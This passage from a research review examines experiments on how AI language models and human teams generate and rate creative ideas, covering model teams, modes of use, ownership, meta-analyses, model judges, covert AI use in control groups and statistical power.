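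The model teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity than the human ideas. If scores follow a bell curve, the average model idea scored higher than about 93% of the human ideas. Almost all of the difference came from novelty (1.29 standard deviations), while usefulness hardly differed (0.08). Model teams did better on all six problems, and the result held when Hu and colleagues accounted for ideas that came from the same team or condition.

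The human teams worked under unfavorable conditions. The 462 participants came mainly from university mailing lists and a recruitment system at Cambridge, and each received £15 for about an hour, regardless of how good their ideas were. Teams talked for up to 12 minutes per problem and submitted one idea. Talking in a group exposed them to the production blocking that Diehl and Stroebe had identified, so the same people might have done better working separately. Model teams exchanged up to 30 or 60 messages, and many began by generating and rating a list of ideas.

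GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in plain language, using fewer than 100 words, which should have removed most differences in style. But the researchers instructed it to keep short ideas short, so a brief human proposal may still have looked less developed than a model's. Microsoft supported the project, and two of the researchers work there, but the study was preregistered and the judges did not know where the ideas came from.

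Single models also did far better than the human teams. One GPT-4.1 agent averaged 0.25 for creativity, and one o3 agent with high reasoning effort averaged 0.31, slightly above the average for model teams. Most of the models' advantage over people therefore did not depend on discussion between models. Hu and colleagues report that each model's best team arrangement significantly outperformed a single agent, but this comparison favours the teams because the researchers picked the best of many arrangements after seeing the scores.

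Models produced all 60 of the ideas that ranked in the top ten for creativity on each problem, 48 of the 60 most novel ideas, and 45 of the 60 most useful. But about 93% of all the ideas came from models, so chance alone would have given them about 56 places on each list. Human ideas were about three times as common among the most novel as their share of all ideas would predict, and even more common among the most useful. People sometimes had extremely novel or extremely useful ideas, but rarely one that was both.

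### Are a model's ideas more or less novel than people's?

Terwiesch and colleagues found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than people's, while Hu and colleagues found ideas from teams of models much more novel than people's. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Terwiesch and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Student products under $50 | Six social, business and imaginary problems |
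| Request | New product ideas | One idea that is novel and useful |
| People | MBA students working alone | Teams choosing one idea in 12 minutes |
| Models | GPT-4 from 2023 | Mostly GPT-4.1 and o3 from 2025 |
| Raters | About 20 potential customers per idea | Five trained judges |
| Standard for novelty | Products the rater had seen | Other solutions to the problem |
| Model's lead in novelty | About −0.4 standard deviations | 1.3 standard deviations |

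The best evidence about what caused the novelty gap between model teams and human teams comes from comparing Hu and colleagues' conditions. GPT-4.1 teams that only listed ideas and picked one scored 0.31 for novelty, the same as the human teams, and those with an open discussion scored 0.34. Novelty rose to 0.61 when the agents had to keep proposing ideas more creative than those they already had. That increase is larger than the overall gap, but the procedure also made the ideas less useful.

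Terwiesch and colleagues' prompt called GPT-4 "a creative entrepreneur" but did not ask for novelty. This difference in instructions could explain much of the conflict between the findings, but not all of it. The choice of model also matters, since o3 teams scored 0.47 for novelty even in open discussion.

The human samples probably contributed as well. The MBA students were taking a course on innovation, and the researchers sampled their ideas at random. The Cambridge teams submitted only the idea they had chosen. Groups often prefer feasible ideas to original ones, as Rietzschel and Nijstad reported, so some teams may have discussed a more novel idea and rejected it.

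The tasks also gave the models different amounts of freedom. A cheap physical product for students is likely to resemble something already on sale. In the plastic waste task, one of the highest-scoring ideas was a fleet of solar-powered blimps that would collect microplastics from city air and turn them into building materials. Judges rated its usefulness from a short description, with no budget or prototype to examine, and such ratings may fall when someone tries to carry out the idea.

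The different standards for novelty are a less likely explanation. Hu and colleagues' judges compared each idea with other solutions, most of which came from models. If the models' ideas were repetitive, that comparison should have made them look less novel and the human ideas more novel.

Neither result supports the claim that models' ideas are generally more or less novel than people's. With suitable instructions, recent models can produce ideas that judges find much more novel than those of a hurried human team. It is unclear how models' ideas would compare with those of trained people who worked separately and had to keep trying to beat their own best idea.

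## Experiments that vary how and when the model is used

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ideas from GPT-4.1 agents scored almost twice as high for novelty when the agents had to keep trying to beat their best idea so far. How people use a model may matter just as much. Several experiments have tested this by giving most or all participants a model and randomly assigning how they use it. An experiment in which everyone has a model can show which use works best, but not whether any of them is better than working without one. Most participants also worked alone with the model, so the results apply to teams only indirectly.

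### Rewriting, suggestions or questions

One experiment did have a group without a model. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the UK to think of a new use for a feature of cars, such as the cameras, sensors or speakers. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or to use GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

- **Rewriting:** the participant wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a more novel, useful and detailed one. The participant could then edit it.
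- **Suggestions:** the participant wrote an idea, then saw three suggestions for making it more novel and three for making it more useful, and revised it without further help.
- **Questions:** the model offered a fact about the car feature or an analogy from another field, and asked how it might inspire a different version. The participant thought of two alternatives, chose one of the three ideas, and answered more questions about it, such as who would use it.
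- **Ordinary chat:** the participant could use the model freely.

Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness, and the quality score was the average of the two ratings. In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products costing less than £40 for UK students, and 320 students rated them. This experiment also had a condition in which the model rewrote the idea in two steps, offering several versions at each step.

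The table shows gains in quality over people without a model, in standard deviations. The other columns are averages from the first experiment.

| Use of the model | Quality, car features | Quality, student products | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
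| Questions | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| One rewrite | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Rewriting in two steps | Not tested | 0.39 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Rewriting and questions significantly improved quality in both experiments, while suggestions and ordinary chat did so in neither. Maier and colleagues group questions and suggestions as "human-led" use, but only questions come close to fitting their abstract's claim that such use improves ideas with no loss of diversity or ownership. Rewriting scored highest in the first experiment, but its lead over questions was only about 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.47.

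Ordinary chat did not help, which is surprising given the gains that Lee and Chung and the Procter & Gamble researchers found. Maier and colleagues suggest that an open-ended task requires some skill in prompting. This fits the Procter & Gamble result, since the employees had just had an hour of training, but Lee and Chung's result is harder to explain this way.

The second experiment also gives a reason for caution about rewriting. Students rated how likely they were to buy each product from 1 to 7. The averages were 2.51 for products developed with questions, 2.34 for unaided products and 2.24 for products the model had rewritten once. Maier and colleagues write in their discussion that a single rewrite raised purchase intent, but their averages show a slight drop. Students apparently found the rewritten products more original and useful but were no keener to buy them.

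A single rewrite also made ideas more alike. In the first experiment, it lowered diversity by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with using no model, while questions raised it by about 0.4. In the second experiment, questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite, but suggestions and ordinary chat led to even more varied ones. However, ideas that differed more from the rest tended to score lower for quality in the first experiment (a correlation of −0.26), and Maier and colleagues suspect that chat users' ideas were varied partly because some strayed from the task.

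People who worked without a model felt most strongly that their ideas were their own. This sense of ownership was about a third of a standard deviation lower among people who answered the model's questions, and 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations lower with the other three uses of the model.

Answering questions took about as much mental effort as working alone, whereas rewriting took much less. The researchers examined 20 conversations from each condition and found that 90% of people in the rewriting condition had simply accepted the model's version. For a company that wants one decent idea with little effort, a rewrite may be better. Questions look better if the company is collecting ideas from many employees or needs them to believe in the result.

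It is less certain that GPT-4.1 itself caused the gain from questions. Participants in that condition had to think of two alternatives and choose among three ideas, while people without a model did not. A printed sheet of similar questions might have helped them too. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because total time spent on the study barely correlated with idea quality (0.02).

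### Telling people to develop ideas with the model

In *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, Luan, Kim and Zhou tested whether people get better at working with a model through practice. In the first of three linked experiments, 162 people worked through ten problems, such as how to keep a local park clean, either alone or with a chatbot. *What's the Secret to Continuous Creativity With Gen AI?*, published by Rice Business, the business school of one of the researchers, reports that people with the chatbot scored significantly higher at first, but those working alone improved with practice and had caught up by the seventh round.

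Scores with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.01 points per round, from about 22 at the start. Based on figures in the paper's supplement, the true change over all ten rounds was probably no more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If most of each solution came from the chatbot, stable scores are to be expected, because people learn from one task to the next and a chatbot that starts afresh does not. The result also means that experiments with a single short task may overstate how much a model helps people who generate ideas regularly.

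In the second experiment, 166 people used ChatGPT to solve three personnel problems at a fictional steel company. Luan and colleagues identified three activities in the conversations: proposing one's own ideas for the model to respond to, asking the model for ideas, and working with it to improve an idea through feedback and revision. Only the third, which they call idea co-development, was associated with more creative solutions, and people did less of it as they went on.

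One conversation in the supplement illustrates the decline. For a problem about employees taking overly long coffee breaks, the participant asked ChatGPT to expand on its suggestion of incentives and then to compare incentives with time-tracking. By the third problem, about theft, the participant pasted in the manager's email, asked for recommendations, and did not develop any of them.

The decline in co-development may have done little harm, however. In the ten-round experiment, the researchers' statistical model links it to a loss of 0.17 points per round, or about 0.15 standard deviations by the end. This correlation may not be causal, because people may spend longer refining promising ideas.

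The third experiment, with another 166 people, tested co-development directly. Between the first and second tasks, some participants read a page of tips that called co-development "the key to creativity". It told them to select a few of the ideas they had generated with the AI and develop these through several exchanges. The tips covered six techniques:

- exchange feedback, for example on which idea is more innovative and which more practical
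- expand an idea
- combine two ideas
- present an idea in a different light, such as employee empowerment instead of surveillance
- cut parts that make an idea unclear
- set a limit, such as a low cost

Participants could still ask for new ideas. Those who read the tips became significantly more creative across tasks, while Rice Business reports that those who received no guidance did not. The tips may have worked for the reason the researchers give, or because they encouraged people to believe that they could do better and that persistence would pay off. A comparison group that received equally encouraging but unrelated advice would have helped separate these explanations. It is also unclear which tips mattered, though in an exploratory analysis of the second experiment, refining ideas was associated with higher creativity and exchanging feedback was not.

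Maier and colleagues' results suggest that a longer exchange is not always better. In their second experiment, rewriting in two steps improved quality by 0.39 standard deviations, no more than a single rewrite did. The tips also don't specify who should refine the ideas. One sample request, "Please expand on this idea", has the model do it, much as Maier and colleagues' rewriting condition did, so an employee could follow the tips and still contribute little.

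### Starting alone before using a model

Gohar and Utley, who ran the study in four companies, recommend thinking alone before turning to a model. Moran Lazar and colleagues tested this order at the fashion retailer H&M, in a Harvard Business School working paper circulated in July 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, reports that 403 office and shop employees looked for more sustainable ways to use retail space. They spent 15 minutes generating ideas and another 15 selecting and explaining one. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three arrangements:

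- GPT-4o throughout
- GPT-4o first, then independent work
- independent work first, then GPT-4o

Employees who spent part of the session working independently felt more ownership of the final idea, especially if they had started that way. Technion's *Ideas Are a Dime a Dozen with GenAI*, a seminar abstract for the same research, calls this a "spark effect", meaning that people feel an idea is theirs if they came up with the first version of it. Employees who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote their idea within the company. Both measures come from answers given straight after the exercise, so the experiment does not show whether anyone later promoted an idea.

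Neither the abstract nor Nordqvist's article reports a result for idea quality. The experiment therefore supports starting alone as a way to make employees feel responsible for an idea, but not as a way to get better ideas. The experiment also doesn't measure how much ownership employees lose by using GPT-4o at all, because everyone in the three groups used it at some point in the session.

People's sense of ownership also depends on what happens after the first idea. According to Technion, employees who started with one of GPT-4o's ideas could come to feel it was theirs by adding their own expertise. Those who started with their own idea could lose that feeling when GPT-4o made it more complete but more generic. Maier and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. People in the rewriting condition began with their own idea, yet they felt no more ownership than people who used ordinary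 chat. But that first idea could be only ten words long, and a fuller draft might have felt more like their own.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that ownership depends on how much people contribute. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story if they had written a longer prompt. Joshi and Vogel attribute this partly to the story staying closer to the prompt. In a study of writing tasks reported by Penn State, about 270 professionals felt nearly 20% less ownership when they copied text generated by AI, but not when they used AI to work on their own ideas. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Pavlick, 2026), a survey, found that some people felt strong ownership even of work they could not have done without AI, because the vision was theirs.

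In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between how much people felt an idea was theirs and how highly experts rated it was 0.02. Companies should not treat a sense of ownership as a sign of quality, because commitment can lead people to keep pursuing bad ideas as well as good ones.

Starting alone may affect the ideas themselves. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 people who used a model either from the start or only after thinking of ideas independently. Those who started independently had an average of 5.6 supporting ideas, compared with 3.9 for the others, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Their ideas also overlapped less with the model's, by about 0.75 standard deviations. This is partly to be expected, because people cannot copy suggestions they haven't seen yet, and less overlap does not make an idea better. The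 diversity of participants' ideas did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Order in teams

In the closest test of this order in teams, however, Huang and colleagues found that early access to the model improved the quality of teams' products, while access only after the idea-collecting stage made no detectable difference. A company that wants the best product should therefore be wary of withholding the model until a team has finished collecting ideas.

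But those students chatted with one another from the start, so the experiment did not test individual thinking before a meeting. The evidence for that comes from Girotra and colleagues, whose groups worked without a model.

Other choices about how a team shares its work have less support. In Li and colleagues' experiment, giving each member their own account had no clear advantage over a shared account. La Scala and colleagues' evidence for sharing ideas in rounds instead of in real time comes from a single classroom.

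The more detailed advice to teams goes beyond what researchers have tested. Nordqvist suggests that members write a first proposal before they see any AI suggestions, revise it with the tool, and explain which details reflect their own knowledge. The H&M experiment supports the first step only for individuals, and only for ownership. Cambridge Judge Business School advises companies to train employees in co-development, but the evidence comes from people who worked individually with a chatbot. Teams might refine ideas better than individuals because members can challenge the model's suggestions, or worse because they have to agree on every change.

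*Innovating with Generative AI* proposes a sequence that starts with private use of a model, but no one has tested the full sequence either. Asking members to write down their own ideas first might reduce the overlap that private use can cause. To test this, researchers could give every team the same model and the same total time, and randomly assign whether members begin by writing their own ideas, using the model or talking with each other.

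## Pooled analyses and the weak points of the evidence

Most experiments with teams are too small to settle much on their own. A meta-analysis can detect effects that single experiments miss, but flaws in those experiments carry over to the pooled result, and existing meta-analyses contain little evidence about teams.

### The average effect on creativity

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total, selected from 691 records in a search up to May 2025. It reports each result as Hedges' g, an effect size in standard deviations, slightly corrected for sample size.

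| Comparison | Studies | Results | Average effect | 95% interval | Likely range of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against people | 21 | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 | −2.1 to 2.0 |
| People with a model against people without | 12 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | −0.9 to 1.4 |
| Diversity with a model against without | 4 | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | −2.0 to 0.3 |

The 95% interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect. The last column, calculated roughly from the published figures, shows how much the true effect may differ between experiments. For people with a model, the variance between studies is 0.326 and the standard error of the average is 0.130, so the range is 0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.326 + 0.130²). A company that repeats such an experiment with its own task and staff could therefore find a large gain or a moderate loss. In all three comparisons,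 Holzner and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance.

The gain of 0.27 is only just statistically significant. When Holzner and colleagues left out one result at a time, the average stayed between 0.20 and 0.34, but its confidence interval sometimes included zero. They found no sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, though a test on 21 results that vary this much could easily miss such a gap.

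Six of the 21 results, and six of the eight with GPT-3.5, come from Lee and Chung's experiments. Their everyday tasks, such as choosing a present, may explain why people gained more from GPT-3.5 (0.59) than from the stronger GPT-4 (0.09).

The apparent tie between models and people is less secure. Small studies gave noticeably different results from large ones, and a standard correction for missing studies moved the average to 0.36 in favor of models (95% interval 0.13 to 0.60). More than half of the 100 results also come from a single paper with 467 participants. Holzner and colleagues removed results one at a time to check that none dominated, but that can't show how the average would change without the whole paper.

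The figure for diversity is based on only six results. Two are from Doshi and Hauser's stories, and judging by its paper's title, a third seems to compare people's stories with stories by models alone. None is from Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains, in which the model kept people's ideas from converging. The average stayed clearly negative whichever result Holzner and colleagues removed, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable for people who work separately, but its size is not.

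None of these averages describes teams. Holzner and colleagues recorded the model, the task and the type of participant for each study, but not whether people worked together. They also searched for titles containing words such as "creative" or "idea", which excluded both *The Cybernetic Teammate* and Li and colleagues' experiment. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* describes a search for studies of AI in group or collaborative brainstorming that yielded only 23, including those found through other papers' references. Kamada and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that whether the benefits for individuals extend to groups was still unexplored.

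### Better than a person, worse than the best

A person with a model can outperform a person alone and still do worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compares each combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than ChatGPT.

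On average, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended, the combinations beat the better of the two by 0.19. That estimate comes from 34 results, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it doesn't establish that people and AI complement each other in creative work. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is stronger (p = 0.006).

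In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.52 to −0.18). On creation tasks, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well, much as in Holzner and colleagues' uncorrected average.

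Comparing combinations with the better of the two is slightly biased against combinations. Even if a person and a model are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any experiment, and the higher score becomes the baseline. With 50 people in each condition and similar noise in the model's scores, this raises the baseline by about 0.08 standard deviations. The bias is largest when the two are closely matched, as they seem to be in creation tasks, but it is too small to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

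*AutoAnalysis* combines creative work with fields such as medicine and programming, and measures of speed with measures of quality, so its figure of 0.53 is not an estimate for brainstorming. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. The agents may have misread some papers, although a second AI system checked the numbers from 30 of them and found no errors. Neither analysis reports a separate result for teams, so they can't show whether colleagues who share a model do better than the model alone.

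### The age of the models

Most of the experiments tested models far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which the agents that read the papers for *AutoAnalysis* were using by October 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 account for 62 of the 127 results in Holzner and colleagues' analysis. Peer review adds to the delay between testing a model and publishing the results, and the Procter & Gamble experiment took about two years to appear in a journal.

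Stronger models probably supply better ideas. In Holzner and colleagues' data, GPT-4 scored about half a standard deviation above people, although models as a whole did not. The effect of newer models on variety is harder to predict. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from scientific papers. Ordinary chat models converged on similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as those of the papers' human authors.

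Deng and colleagues found the opposite trend, with gpt-5.6-sol producing a narrower range of product ideas than GPT-4o. The two studies may not conflict, because Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses across several models, while Deng and colleagues put the same question to one model in separate conversations. A company that gives everyone the same tool is closer to the situation Deng and colleagues tested.

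Experiments with 2023 models are a poor guide to the quality of a current model's suggestions, but they may be a somewhat better guide to how people use them. A better model won't necessarily make a team better at recognising its best idea, and it could give members even less reason to come up with ideas of their own.

### Models as judges

Rating thousands of ideas is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a model do it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested this approach on 100 short stories by people and 100 by five models. People and a model judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, with authorship hidden.

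Human raters scored the models' stories significantly higher on two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge scored them significantly higher on all 11 and gave every model-written story full marks on six. On a five-point scale, it rated the models' stories 0.70 points higher for novelty, while people rated them only 0.15 higher. For overall creativity, the two gaps were almost identical (0.10 and 0.11 points). The judge gave nearly every story close to 5, which made even small gaps significant but also makes its scores of little use for finding the best idea in a set.

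Bao and colleagues found a similar preference when models rated scientific hypotheses for novelty on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the two sets 6.67 and 4.36. No independent expert rated both sets, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in novelty. But the scientists did rate the models' hypotheses, and no model judge's scores correlated with theirs above 0.35.

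Agreement is no better in other fields. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.16 between the scores of models and of human reviewers. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) ranked models by their marketing ideas, and the model judges' rankings correlated with people's at 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the judge. Domanti and colleagues showed that correcting for length can remove some of the bias, but this correction isn't enough to make a weak judge reliable.

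This problem largely does not affect the main results on teams. Li and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the Procter & Gamble researchers all used human raters who did not know which condition the work came from. In Holzner and colleagues' comparison of people with and without a model, human judges other than the participants scored 19 of the 21 results. Human raters may also favor fluent text, but the rewriting test by Terwiesch and colleagues suggests that this has only a small effect on ratings of product ideas.

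### Control groups that secretly use AI

If people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, the experiment underestimates what the tool can do. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an online survey in the summer of 2025 and recorded how participants typed and pasted their answers. They suspected language model use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, and by over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

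These figures are uncertain because nobody knows who used a model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that software detectors, participants' behavior and their own admissions give different estimates. An earlier study cited by Xu and Malkin estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model for a summarising task.

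If people in the control group who secretly use AI benefit as much as those assigned to use it, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the share of the control group that doesn't cheat. A true gain of 0.37 standard deviations would be measured as 0.33 if 10% of the control group cheats, 0.22 if 40% does and 0.07 if 80% does. *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through crowdsourcing sites gained less from AI than other participants. This is consistent with more secret use in their control groups, but these participants may also have made less effort to use the tool well.

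Researchers can make cheating harder. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants worked in full-screen mode and could not paste text from outside. The researchers also checked whether people in the control group paused and revised as writers normally do, and excluded the one person who did not. They acknowledged that this person might have been a confident writer, and such checks cannot stop someone from reading ideas off a phone. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but AI use on Prolific was so low that this could be due to chance.

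Not all researchers take such precautions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which only five researchers (11.4%) used detection software, although 60% of those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience had noticed answers written by AI.

Secret use of a model is probably a smaller problem in the team experiments. Procter & Gamble's employees worked remotely and could have opened a chatbot, but widespread cheating should have lengthened the proposals from the control conditions, which were less than half as long as those written with the model. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the teams without a model also seem mostly to have worked unaided, since they wrote down about four ideas, compared with 20 for teams with one.

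### Designs that hide a gain or exaggerate it

Fixing the number of ideas and the session length hides a model's gains in quantity and speed. Maier and colleagues had each person submit one idea, and Hemmatian and colleagues ran four-minute sessions, with five ideas chosen after each. These limits make quality easier to compare, but they remove any benefit from having more ideas to choose from.

The benefit of generating more ideas could be large. When Domanti and colleagues set no limit on the number of ideas, students produced about eight uses per object and ChatGPT-4o about 22. If both lists had the same average quality and spread, the best of 22 ideas would be about 0.5 standard deviations better than the best of eight. That is more than the 0.37 that individuals gained at Procter & Gamble with the number of ideas held constant. The real advantage would be smaller, because a model's ideas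 overlap and teams often choose badly among ideas.

Other designs may exaggerate the gain because people given the model also receive something else, such as the hour of training at Procter & Gamble. The chat users in Maier and colleagues' study had no such training and showed no measurable gain. If training explained the whole difference between the two studies' results, it would account for nearly all of the Procter & Gamble gain, but the tasks and participants also differed.

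People may also try harder for a while because the tool is new. Holzner and colleagues note that every study in their analysis took place at a single point in time, so none could show whether a gain fades. In a five-day experiment by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT users still had a large lead in total novelty on the last day. This offers some reassurance, but five days is a short time to get used to a tool.

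Testing several outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. The papers in *AutoAnalysis* supplied an average of 4.7 results each. If an experiment measures five unrelated outcomes and the model affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 11 outcomes, it is 43%. Outcomes such as novelty and quality usually rise and fall together, which lowers the risk.

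Tutone and colleagues ran 11 tests on their human ratings and found two significant differences. The smaller p-value was 0.005, but the strictest common correction for running 11 tests requires a p-value below 0.0045, so neither difference would remain significant under it. *AutoAnalysis* tested many features of the experiments without a correction, so its finding that combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work (p = 0.031) is only tentative.

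For the question of teams, the missing nominal group matters more than any of these. None of the team experiments included a planned comparison with people who worked separately, each with a model, and then pooled their ideas. Diehl and Stroebe's results show how much this comparison can matter. Hemmatian and colleagues provide a partial substitute, because every student in their experiment also worked alone for two minutes. Pooling two students' lists would give a nominal pair, though one without a model and with half the working time. To add the proper condition, researchers would only have to assign some people to separate rooms and combine their lists.

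### How many teams an experiment needs

An experiment with too few teams will usually miss a modest gain. The standard calculation for two equal groups gives the number of teams needed in each condition:

teams per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the true gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a gain of 0.15, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 teams in each condition.

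| True gain | Where researchers estimated a gain of this size | Teams per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Pairs at Procter & Gamble | 697 |
| 0.27 | Holzner and colleagues' average | 215 |
| 0.37 | Individuals at Procter & Gamble | 115 |
| 0.40 | Li and colleagues' teams | 98 |
| 0.83 | Huang and colleagues' teams | 23 |

Kamada and colleagues had eight groups in each condition, Han and Ren about 20 pairs, Huang and colleagues about 30 teams, and Li and colleagues about 40. The Procter & Gamble experiment had about 120 pairs, so the interval for the difference between pairs with and without the model runs from slight harm to a gain of 0.39. None of these experiments could reliably detect even the average gain that Holzner and colleagues found.

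Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 120 pairs in each condition, a true gain of 0.15 has only about a 21% chance of reaching significance, and only estimates above 0.25 are significant. If journals and newspapers mainly report significant results, readers will mostly see estimates at least two-thirds larger than the real gain.

A large enough experiment would be expensive but feasible. Two conditions with 700 four-person teams each would require 5,600 people. Hu and colleagues paid each participant £15 for about an hour. At that rate, paying the participants would cost £84,000, excluding the cost of rating their work.

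Better ratings would reduce the number of pairs needed. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, about three raters scored each proposal, and they agreed so little (a correlation of about 0.2) that much of the variation in scores between proposals was noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of ten has 0.71. A gain that takes 700 pairs per condition to detect with three raters would take about 420 with ten. Hiring more raters may be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more employees for a day.

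### Ratings before and after someone carries out the idea

In nearly all of these experiments, raters see only a description of an idea, so they have to guess how well it would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested such guesses by having people carry out ideas for research on language models. Some of the ideas came from expert researchers and the rest from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had rated the model's ideas higher than the researchers' ideas.

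Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen, without telling them the idea's source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. A new panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

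| Score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas went from ahead to behind, but the final gap was not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. It was significant on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore firmly shows that the model's ideas lost their early lead, but not that they were worse.

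Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's plans were also impractical. Six of its 24 ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

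People spent 94 hours on average working on the model's ideas and 113 on the experts' ideas. The difference may have lowered the model's final scores a little, although reviewers found the code equally good and the work equally faithful to the original idea. Early and late scores for the same idea were only weakly related in most cases, so the first ratings were a poor guide to individual ideas from either source.

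The drop may be a different size for business ideas, because all the ideas tested concerned ways of prompting language models, the projects were few, and the model is now old. The balance between people and models also varies by field. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics research by AI and by people, and found that the AI's ideas were already worse by 2.23 standard deviations and its execution was worse by 0.90.

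But raters of business ideas often have to make the same kind of assumption, as Hu and colleagues' judges did with the plastic-collecting blimps. Some of a product's value is easier to judge in advance, because people can tell from a description whether they want such a product. Teams also choose and edit a model's suggestions, and employees who know the factory may reject those that would fail there.

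*Collaborating with AI Agents* ran the only market test among these experiments, using advertisements on X. Its result resembles Si and colleagues' because the group of ads that an AI judge rated higher did not get detectably more clicks. A company could test whether the same is true of product ideas by funding a random sample of proposals written with and without a model, instead of only the highest rated, and comparing their results.
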